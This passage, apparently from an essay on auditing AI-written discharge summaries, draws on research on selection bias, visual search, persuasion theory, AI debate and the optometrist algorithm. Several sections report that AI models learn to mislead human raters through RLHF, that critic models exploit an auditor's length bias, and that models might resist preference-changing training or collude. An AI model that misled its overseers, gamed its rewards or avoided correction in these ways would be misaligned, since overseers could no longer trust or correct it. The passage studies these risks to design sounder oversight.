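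An auditor needs to know how the selector chose her evidence, but telling her has only a weak effect. The participants in both experiments knew about the selection and neglected it anyway. Prompting her to use the information should help. For example, before the physician estimates the fault rate, she could write down how many letters she hasn't seen and how many of them she expects to be faulty. But the prompts in these experiments removed only about half to two thirds of the bias. If the hospital needs an accurate fault rate, it should calculate one from the selection probabilities instead of asking the physician to estimate it.

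### Patterns that come from the sample

Selection can also change what a set of outputs seems to have in common. Researchers often try to work out what a single unit inside a language model responds to by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for a theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for Google's language model BERT, using several collections of text, including Wikipedia and a corpus of books. For the same unit, the top sentences from one collection could have a clear theme, while those from another had a different one. A researcher who used only one collection could have been confident in a wrong conclusion about what the unit responds to.

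The paper traces the illusion to two causes. First, each collection covers only a narrow slice of the sentences that people write. Second, BERT's internal representation places similar sentences close together, so the ones that score highest on almost any measure tend to resemble each other.

Reading only the top of a ranked list from one source is still risky, even with models newer and much larger than BERT. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later guarded against this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). When they studied the internal features of a small language model, they looked at examples from the whole range of activation, as well as the strongest ones.

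The physician faces the same danger if a screen ranks letters by how odd they sound. The top 20 from orthopaedics might all be terse, while the top 20 from the hospice ward are long and full of euphemisms. Before she decides what the suspicious letters have in common, she should read letters from several wards, including some with middling and low scores.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

In earlier examples, the physician's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same whatever the prevalence. That is probably false.

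Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists later studies that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). These professionals work at very low prevalence. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

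The rarity of each kind of fault may matter more than the overall fault rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The faulty discharge summaries make up 2% of the pile. If they mislead in 20 equally common ways, each occurs in only 0.1% of the summaries.

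Sometimes the cause is haste. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get used to answering "absent" and start answering that way too quickly. If that is the physician's problem, letting her change her last verdict might fix it.

Otherwise, the selector can make faults less rare. The screen already does this by raising prevalence from 2% to 15%. Where there is no screen, the selector can insert letters with known faults. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback.

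Becker and colleagues repeated this with students who searched for a T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of the displays. Some students had a burst of 50 extra displays midway through, half of which contained a T. Others had 50 extra displays scattered throughout, all of which contained a T. The computer revealed the right answer after each extra display. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, with no clear difference between them.

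In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The result is less encouraging for auditors: when every extra display contained the same target, students got better at finding that target but no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, where 80% of the extra displays contained one target and 20% the other, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they saw most often in the extra displays, but didn't examine more of each display. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

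The inserted faults have to resemble the ones the auditor is looking for, which is difficult when nobody can define those faults. If the hospital inserts letters with wrong drug doses because those are easy to make, the physician may get better at spotting wrong doses but no better at spotting misleading letters. The hospital should insert letters that several physicians have already judged misleading, and those letters should mislead in different ways. Adding ten of these to her 100 letters would take half an hour.

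It is unclear whether that half-hour is worthwhile. The bursts in the 2007 study also raised false alarms, whereas Becker and colleagues found no increase. But a T is hard to mistake for anything else when you look straight at it, and their students almost never raised false alarms anyway. Subtle faults in letters may be more like the guns and knives that people searched for in 2007. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. A second reader is therefore a serious alternative, though more expensive.

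### A standard that widens

Some faults are easy to find, but it is hard to decide whether they are bad enough to count. Rarity can then have the opposite effect and make people flag more.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each one was blue. After the first 200 dots, blue ones became rare for some people, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The others kept seeing the original mix and didn't change their standard.

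The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent. It also worked in reverse, so people became stricter about what counted as blue when blue dots became more common.

In the experiment closest to an audit, participants acted as an ethics board and decided which of 240 proposed scientific studies researchers should be allowed to run. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

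An audit can easily recreate these conditions. Suppose the physician reads 100 letters that the screen flagged, 15% of which are faulty, and then 100 that it didn't flag, of which about one in 180 is faulty. Faulty letters become rare halfway through, and she may start to flag letters that she would have passed earlier. Because each letter in the second pile counts for 90, two extra false alarms there would add 180 to the estimated number of faulty letters, when the true number is 200. Shuffling the two piles together would keep prevalence at about 8% throughout and take no extra effort.

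In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback partly explains why Wolfe's participants missed rare targets while Levari's saw too many. They repeated the dot experiment with 60 online workers, 51 of whom they included in the analysis, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they got feedback after every answer, and more willing to when they got none. Sensitivity barely changed in either case, so the shift was in people's criterion for calling a dot blue.

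Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more, while people with feedback notice that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms and answer "yes" less. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, had mostly the same results, except that people who had already done the version with feedback kept their strict standard afterwards and didn't widen their category.

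Levari worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication. A researcher is still looking for collaborators on a new replication of the 2018 study, through FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page.

None of these experiments used AI outputs. The closest evidence may be the study by Shankar and colleagues, where two practitioners relaxed a criterion that outputs often failed. Levari's results would predict this relaxation when faults are common, though it could have other causes.

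The physician rarely gets feedback, so the dot experiments suggest that she would become stricter about tone as misleading letters became rare. But Becker's students also got no feedback on the real displays, and they still missed many targets. The physician could therefore become too strict about tone while overlooking more wrong doses in long letters.

Giving the auditor a fixed set of sound, faulty and borderline reference letters to look at from time to time may not reduce the shift. In control experiments by Lyu and colleagues, having examples made no difference to it.

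Reference letters may be more useful for detecting a shift in the auditor's standard than for preventing one. The selector could mix the same 20 borderline letters into the auditor's work in the first week and again in the last, without telling her which they are. If she flags six of them the first time and twelve the second, her standard has probably moved, and somebody should recheck her recent flags. She might remember some of the letters, so a long gap between the two readings would help.

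### When to tell the auditor how a letter was found

The physician needs to know how the selector found a letter before she can draw conclusions about the whole pile. But knowing that a screen flagged the letter could influence her verdict on it.

Forensic scientists have the same problem. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each one compared two prints after hearing that they were from a notorious FBI mistake, which had linked an innocent American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The prints were actually a pair that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Only one examiner declared a match again. Three said that the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

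That study tested only five people, and the story it used was extremely suggestive. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six examiners more ordinary information, such as that a suspect had confessed. The examiners changed four of 24 earlier verdicts when they had this information and two of 24 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Examiners also contradict themselves without any prompting. In a 2012 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues showed examiners the same prints again after about seven months, and the examiners failed to repeat roughly one in ten of their correct matches. Dramatic context can probably overturn an expert's verdict, but these studies don't establish how much a routine remark like "the screen flagged this one" would matter.

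Sequential unmasking delays contextual information rather than withholding it permanently. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA analysis in 2008. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile, which could otherwise influence how she reads an ambiguous sample. Dror and others later extended the idea to other kinds of evidence. In their version, examiners may revise a judgement after seeing more, but they have to record the change.

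An audit of discharge summaries could follow the same principle:

1. The physician reads a letter without knowing why the selector chose it. She records her verdict and how sure she is.
2. She sees the patient's chart and records any change.
3. She sees any AI critique or highlighted passages and again records any change.
4. After the last letter, she learns how the selector chose them all, how many it searched and how many faults it found. Only then does she estimate the fault rate.

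This order keeps the selector's suspicions from influencing the auditor's first verdict but still gives her the information she needs for the estimate. It works better if the set includes letters the screen didn't flag, since otherwise she can guess that every letter is under suspicion.

The physician does need some context from the start, namely the ward and the diagnosis, because what counts as misleading depends on them. Deciding which context is relevant also takes judgement, so a colleague who won't be reading the letters should decide beforehand.

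### Lineups

Even with no hints from the selector, an expert who looks hard enough at a few letters will probably find something odd about them. Statisticians face the same problem with graphs, because people easily see patterns in random scatter. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009), Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed a test for this called the lineup, after the police procedure.

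The analyst hides the real plot among 19 plots of artificial data that contain no pattern. For example, to test whether height and income are related, the analyst can use a computer to shuffle the incomes among the people 19 times and plot each result. Someone who hasn't seen the real plot then picks the plot that looks most different from the rest. If height and income are unrelated, the real plot is similar to the others, so the viewer has a 1-in-20 chance of picking it. This is the same 5% risk of a false alarm used in many statistical tests.

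More viewers make the test stricter. If three people each see the real plot among a fresh set of 19 others, the chance that at least two pick it by luck is about 0.7%.

Lineups suit tacit expertise because the viewer doesn't have to describe the pattern. They can also counteract suspicion. In a 1987 study by the criminologist Larry Miller, students trained in hair comparison judged whether hairs from a crime scene matched a suspect's. They were wrong about 30% of the time when they had only the suspect's hair to compare, and about 4% of the time when it was one of several samples.

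In an audit, the physician could take a letter that troubles her, hide it among 19 others and ask a colleague which one would most mislead a family doctor. The colleague must not have seen the letter before, so the physician can't take the test herself. Choosing the other 19 is harder, because nobody can produce a sound letter by shuffling data. They have to be about real patients, and they should match the suspect letter in ward, diagnosis and length. Otherwise the colleague might pick the suspect letter because, for example, it is the only one about a child.

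The 19 other letters don't all have to be sound. If 2% of letters are faulty, there is about a 32% chance that at least one of the 19 is. The colleague may then pick that letter instead of the suspect one, so the test is more likely to miss a real fault. If the suspect letter is no different from the rest, the chance of picking it by luck is still 1 in 20.

Selection can also bias a lineup. If the suspect letter is the one that a screen ranked as the oddest of 10,000, it will probably stand out among 19 ordinary letters whether or not it is misleading. A fairer comparison would use letters that scored almost as high on the screen. To test whether a new version of the AI system writes differently, the auditor could use a lineup of one batch of letters from the new version and 19 from the old one, but reading 20 batches of five letters would take five hours.

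The colleague needs an hour to read a lineup of 20 single letters. If the physician has two suspect letters that seem to share a fault, they can be hidden in separate groups, each with four other letters. The colleague then reads only ten letters, which takes half an hour. The chance of picking both suspect letters by luck is 1 in 25, but one wrong pick fails the test.

If the colleague picks the suspected letter, that is evidence that it stands out to someone who didn't know it was under suspicion. It could stand out for a harmless reason, so the colleague should then check it against the chart. The letter may still be faulty if the colleague doesn't pick it, since the colleague may lack the physician's ability to spot this fault.

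## What if the selector wants a particular verdict?

Random sampling doesn't favor any verdict, but the physician may be seeing letters chosen by a developer that wants to sell its discharge-summary system to her hospital. The audited model also selects evidence when it reports on its own work or answers her questions about a letter, and its training may have pushed it towards whatever reports earn approval. Both the developer and the model could mislead her using only true statements.

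### Keeping quiet

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom gave the classic argument that withholding evidence doesn't work on a suspicious audience. Suppose the developer has measured its system's fault rate, which is 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. The developer can show the physician the result or withhold it, but can't fake it.

1. A developer with a result of 1% shows it, because no other result looks better.
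2. Silence therefore means 2% or worse. A developer with a result of 2% now does better by showing it than by letting her assume something worse.
3. The same reasoning then applies to a developer with a result of 5%.
4. Only a developer with a result of 10% gains nothing by speaking, so silence amounts to admitting to 10%.

All the physician has to do is treat silence as the worst possible news, and everything comes out.

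The argument works only if she knows that a result exists. Suppose a system is equally likely to be good or bad, and only half of all developers test theirs. Developers with good results publish them. The silent developers are the half who never tested and the quarter who tested and got a bad result, so a silent developer's system is bad with probability two thirds, which is higher than the average of one half but far from certain. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of case in 1985. A hospital can make the argument apply again by requiring developers to register every evaluation before they run it, which makes a missing result visible.

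She must also be able to say what evidence is missing, and it is harder to fix the problem when she can't. If the developer leaves out the fault rate, the physician can be suspicious because she knows that every system has one. But if the developer sends her Mrs Hale's letter with the drug chart, the temperature chart and the X-ray report, all genuine, she has no reason to ask for the nursing notes from the second night. Without a definition of the fault, an auditor doesn't know to ask for the evidence that would reveal it. Selection neglect makes this worse, since people often ignore missing evidence even when they know exactly what it is.

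### An honest test that misleads

A developer that can design the test may not need to hide anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant. In an audit with the same numbers, the system is sound with probability 0.3, and the physician approves it if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. She would reject it without any evidence, and would approve it 30% of the time if the test were perfect.

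The developer instead commits in advance to a test that every sound system passes and that a faulty system passes three times in seven. It might do this by testing mostly letters about short, simple hospital stays, where the fault seldom appears. Out of 100 such systems, the results would be:

| | Sound | Faulty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass, so she approves | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail, so she rejects | 0 | 40 | 40 |

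A system that passes is exactly 50% likely to be sound, so she approves it, and the developer wins approval 60% of the time. The developer has told her how the test works and reported the result truthfully, and she has reasoned correctly. Yet she is wrong about 30 systems in 100, as she would have been if she had rejected them all without looking, so the test did not help her.

The auditor can do better by setting a stricter standard. If she approves only systems that are at least 90% likely to be sound, the developer's best test lets through about three faulty systems along with the 30 sound ones. This standard seems too strict for any single decision, because it rejects systems that are probably sound. But it forces the developer to offer a better test, as long as the developer believes she will stick to it.

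Committing in advance is a strong assumption, and developers who don't commit can do more damage. Suppose the developer secretly runs the test three times, with chance affecting each run independently, and reports a pass if any run passes. A faulty system then has an 81% chance of passing at least once. If the physician believes there was a single run, she will approve 87 systems in 100, and only about 35% of those will be sound.

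A trained model resembles a developer that has committed to a way of reporting, since the model's own way of reporting stays roughly fixed until somebody retrains it. But the auditor would have to learn what that way is. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* research agenda suggests both disclosure and persuasion theory as starting points for studying what AI models will reveal. It raises the question of whether restricting the form of a misaligned model's messages could make it reveal more. It also notes that most of economics treats the sender's preferences as fixed, whereas training can change a model's preferences in response to what it does. A model aware of this might act to avoid the change.

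### Who chooses what to check

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) considers a listener who sets the rules in advance but can check only one of two facts that a speaker knows. Whether the listener should also choose which fact to check depends on what makes a request acceptable.

One of their examples can be recast as an audit. The system has one score for letters about routine patients and another for letters about intensive care patients. Each lies between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely, and the system is acceptable if the two add up to at least 1. If the physician always checks the routine score and approves the system when it is at least 0.5, she will be wrong a quarter of the time. Under the best rule, the developer chooses which score to show, and she approves if it is at least two thirds. She is then wrong only a sixth of the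 time. Since the developer will show its higher score, she can infer that the other one is no higher.

Now suppose that each kind of letter is either good or bad, that a system should be approved only if both kinds are good, and that each is good with probability 0.7. If the developer chooses which kind she sees, it will show her a good one whenever it has one. A system with one bad kind then looks the same as a system with none, and she will wrongly approve 42% of systems. If she chooses, she will pick the bad kind in half of those systems and wrongly approve only 21%.

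Faults are usually like the second example, because good routine letters don't make up for dangerous ones about intensive care. The auditor should therefore choose at least some of what she checks, and her choices should be unpredictable, since a developer that knows what she will check can improve that and leave the rest as it is.

### Selectors who want opposite verdicts

Another option is to add a second selector who wants the opposite verdict. Milgrom and John Roberts (*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, 1986) found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for knowledge and sophistication. For example, the physician doesn't have to know that the nursing notes matter if someone who wants her to reject the letter knows that they do.

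*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies this idea to AI. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and criticise each other's case, and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that training systems to win debates makes them honest. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. In many of these experiments, the judge is an AI auditor instead of a person.

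In the best-known version, the debaters answer a question about a short story that they have read and the judge hasn't. They can quote from the story, and a program marks each quotation that matches the text word for word. As in Milgrom's argument, a debater can therefore leave out a passage but can't fake one. The opponent can quote whatever the debater left out.

After early experiments with short debates found no significant benefit, this format produced good results:

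- Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters. Human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.
- Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI auditors were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.
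- *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, as the title of *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) indicates, found that training debaters to win also helped the judge.

But a judge who can't see the story benefits from anyone who finds the right passage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, most of which hid nothing from the judge. The judges were language models, mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When no text was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

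A more useful finding for audits is that when a single AI consultant chose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when an opponent was present, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### Debates in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tested debate without a hidden text and with people who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with different beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They were right 70.1% of the time with debate. AI auditors that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

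Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, people who abandoned their false beliefs and guessed would have reached 50%, so 57.6% is a modest result. Combining several people's votes after the debate, with more weight on confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%, but discussing the debate as a group added nothing.

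The AI auditors in the same study gave mixed results. When they started without an artificial belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and another copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree with the solution. A weaker AI auditor then judged whether the solution was correct. The auditor's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairs of models, this score was 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the other two, debate made no significant difference.

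In *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, debate helped when the critic was better than the auditor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the auditor checked the critic's claims for itself. In one case where it helped, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected requests only if *s* was smaller than *n*. After the critic pointed this out, the auditor worked through a request with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. It then rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic. In a case where debate didn't help, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0, but the auditor dismissed the objection because it wrongly claimed that the code handled this case separately.

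A critic can even discourage the auditor from doing its own checking. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the auditor had checked for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate. The explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairs. The later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique worked about as well as a full debate.

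People can also respond to features of a debate that have nothing to do with the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by making them longer, adding jargon or including a logical fallacy. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric could have a smaller effect. The rewriting also followed fixed recipes, so the debaters could have been subtler.

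Participants in the same study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so the difference could come from speaking order or from those two stories being easier.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The most serious theoretical objection to debate concerns obfuscated arguments. A debater might defend a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent might know that the claim is false but be unable to find the wrong step without an impractical amount of computation. The debater may not know where the error is either. If the opponent loses whenever it can't point to a flaw, a dishonest debater can win with arguments like this.

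UK AISI's sketch of how a developer might argue that debate training is safe relies on a new kind of debate, called prover-estimator debate, to solve this problem. One side, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator can express doubt without locating the flaw. For instance, if it gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9% and the steps are independent, the whole argument is only about 37% likely to hold.

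This reply assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument violates this assumption, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the probability of the whole argument from 37% to 90%. Hardly anyone could tell whether a step's probability is 99.9% or 99.99%. For such questions the method gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. AISI's sketch leaves open how often important questions are unstable, and whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice as often as the theory suggests.

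### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

The same sketch assumes that people's answers are good enough to train on. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but debaters could learn to exploit systematic ones. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, writing for UK AISI, proposed a way to limit the damage when nobody knows where the systematic mistakes are.

In his proposal, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Their debate ultimately rests on a person's answers to simpler questions. Assume that the person is wrong on at most a share ε of questions *x* drawn from some distribution μ. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions, and he can replace the person's answer to any marked question with whatever he likes. The rule must satisfy

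Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ

so he can mark no more questions than the person might get wrong. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument that survives any such set of errors.

Suppose the questions are whether each of the 10,000 letters is misleading, and ε is 1%. Bob can overrule the physician on up to 100 letters. If Alice's claim depends on a single letter, he can win by overruling that verdict, but if it depends on a pattern across 500 letters, he can change at most a fifth of the verdicts.

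Irving points out that choosing μ is difficult because skilled debaters could steer towards the strange letters that the physician usually gets wrong, even if she is right about 99% of ordinary ones. Bob's rule is also far too large to write down, so Irving suggests keeping a frozen copy of Bob and asking it about each question. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

Readers of the post raised further problems. One asked how anyone could check ε by experiment without right answers to compare with. A reply suggested that larger teams of experts with more time could give some indication, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. Another problem is that a true claim can depend on a few particular answers, so Bob can defeat it by overruling only those.

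### Training on approval

A model can become a biased selector without anyone asking it to. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the model learns to produce more of the kinds they rate highly. This rewards work that looks right to the rater, whether or not it is right.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had between three and ten minutes to judge a model's computer programs or its answers to questions about long stories. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs, so their hit rate as auditors fell by the same amounts.

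Later work has looked for a remedy, mostly with AI auditors supplying the approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker model, the auditor. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them to check accuracy. With no critic, the auditor's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, the auditor's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with this self-criticism, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

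The critic learned to exploit the auditor too. In early runs, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the auditor was biased towards long texts. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and Janzer's team think debate training probably leads to such exploitation by default. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions became more accurate but critics increasingly fooled the auditor with spurious objections.

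The physician's verdicts could cause the same problem if the developer trains its next system on the letters she approved, because this would reward the misleading ones she missed. The hospital could withhold some physicians' verdicts from the developer and use only those to measure the new system. This wouldn't prevent the system from learning to mislead, but the hospital could more easily notice if approval rose only among the physicians whose verdicts the system had learned from.

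### Showing cases instead of arguing

Debate seems to work better with a judge who can follow an argument than with one who relies on tacit expertise. The side that wants the physician to reject Mrs Hale's letter may be able to say only that the letter gives the wrong impression, while the other side can defend every sentence. AISI's sketch describes a related problem, that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. A debate that reduces everything to deductive steps could miss them.

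But opposed selectors don't have to argue. The 2018 debate paper included an experiment in which two AI agents took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, each trying to make a small image classifier choose a different digit. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time when the competing agents chose them and 59.4% when they were chosen at random. The classifier couldn't give reasons or follow them, so it is a crude model of a tacit judge. A physician reading a letter is much more complicated, and the right answer in that case is much less clear.

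In an audit, one selector could look for passages in the chart that make a letter seem misleading, and the other for passages that make it seem fair. For Mrs Hale, the first would probably show the nursing notes from the second night, and the second might show that she was walking to the bathroom by day twelve. Neither selector would comment. The physician would record a verdict on the letter before seeing either set, as in sequential unmasking, and would never have to say what was wrong with the letter.

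This arrangement has its own risks. Nearly every long hospital stay includes an alarming hour, so a selector that searches the whole chart could pick out that hour and make a sound letter look misleading. Seeded cases with sound letters would show whether this raises her false-alarm rate. Length and order could also influence her, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, so both sides should get the same number of words and take turns going first. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same passage. UK AISI's economics agenda covers how independent AI models need to be for such schemes to work, and how to stop them colluding.

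Liu's study offers slight support for the idea that pointing people towards concrete evidence might help. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who had already worked out who was guilty may have found it easier to cite physical evidence, so drawing attention to it might not improve accuracy.

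The debate experiments described here don't show whether any of this would help a judge who relies on tacit expertise. Their human judges read arguments about questions with known answers, and most had no special expertise. None of the experiments asked experts to find a fault they couldn't define, or compared showing them cases with giving them arguments. A hospital could make that comparison with seeded letters by dividing its physicians into three groups, which would see each letter alone, with opposed passages, or with opposed arguments. It should measure sensitivity, not just the hit rate.

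## How do other fields diagnose interactively?

In most of the audits described so far, the selector fixes the evidence set before the physician reads her first letter. Optometrists, engineers, programmers and doctors often use each answer to choose what to look at next. Some of their methods only require a person who can judge the case in front of them, which suits an auditor who can't define the fault. These methods are meant to find out what is wrong, rather than how common the fault is.

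### Choosing between two lenses

Patients who need glasses can't tell an optometrist their prescription, but they can say which of two lenses is clearer. For each eye, the prescription is usually three numbers: the overall strength of the lens, the extra strength it needs in one direction to correct astigmatism, and the angle of that direction. An eye examination finds them roughly as follows:

1. The optometrist picks a starting lens, based on the patient's old glasses or on an instrument that measures how the eye focuses light.
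2. The optometrist changes the overall strength in small steps, usually a quarter of a dioptre (the unit of lens strength), and asks whether the letters on a chart look clearer.
3. To correct astigmatism, the optometrist holds up a special lens that shifts the correction one way and, when flipped over, shifts it equally far the other way. The patient says which view is better, "one or two".
4. The optometrist moves the prescription towards the patient's choice and offers a new pair, stopping when neither view is better.

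If the two views look equally good at the end, the current prescription is probably about right, because the views differ from it by the same amount in opposite directions.

A patient's preference alone can mislead an optometrist. Short-sighted patients often prefer a lens that is too strong because it makes the letters look smaller and blacker, so optometrists add strength only if the patient can then read more of the chart. Even with this check, two examinations of the same eye can easily differ by a quarter of a dioptre.

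An audit could use the same procedure on Mrs Hale's letter. An editor would write one version that says more about intensive care and one that says less, and the physician would pick one. They would repeat this until the physician had no preference. This would show how much emphasis she thinks intensive care deserves without her having to put it into words. But a letter can vary in far more than three ways, and there is no wall chart to check her preference against. The closest equivalent would be to show the version she chose to a family doctor and ask how ill Mrs Hale had been.

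### Tuning a fusion machine by judgement

Physicists have used the optometrist's procedure to tune a machine with over a thousand adjustable parameters. *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment with the Optometrist Algorithm* (Baltz, Trask and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team from Google and the fusion company Tri Alpha Energy tuned the machine, which confines plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. There was no agreed score for how good a plasma was, and a fully automatic search might have chosen settings that damaged the equipment.

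The team grouped the parameters into fewer than 30 broader controls and then worked as follows:

1. At the start of each day, they repeated a few recent experiments, and an expert chose the best as the reference.
2. The algorithm changed all the controls in use at once, by random amounts, and the machine ran with the new settings.
3. The expert compared the new result with the reference, using all the available measurements, and judged it better, worse or "about the same".
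4. If the new result was better or about the same, it became the reference. Otherwise the old one stayed.

Accepting ties helps the search avoid getting stuck at settings that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. The algorithm also adjusted the size of its changes so that the expert would accept about a third of them, because if the expert accepts nearly all of them, the changes are probably too small.

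The expert had to recognise a better plasma, but didn't have to explain the choice or stick to one goal. The team first tried to keep the plasma stable for longer, but when the operator noticed that its total energy sometimes rose briefly, they pursued that instead.

Over seven days in September 2015, they ran 150 trials with the algorithm. In the best one, the plasma gained energy faster than it lost it, for the first time in the machine's history. Its ions were at 680 electronvolts, compared with 370 in a typical run. The effect appeared again when the team repeated the settings that day, and in two more repeats three days later. The size of the improvement is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the rate of energy loss fell by more than half, but the results section gives a fall from about 1,250 to 1,000 per second or less, which could be as little as a fifth. One part of the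 loss, the heat that electrons conduct away, did halve.

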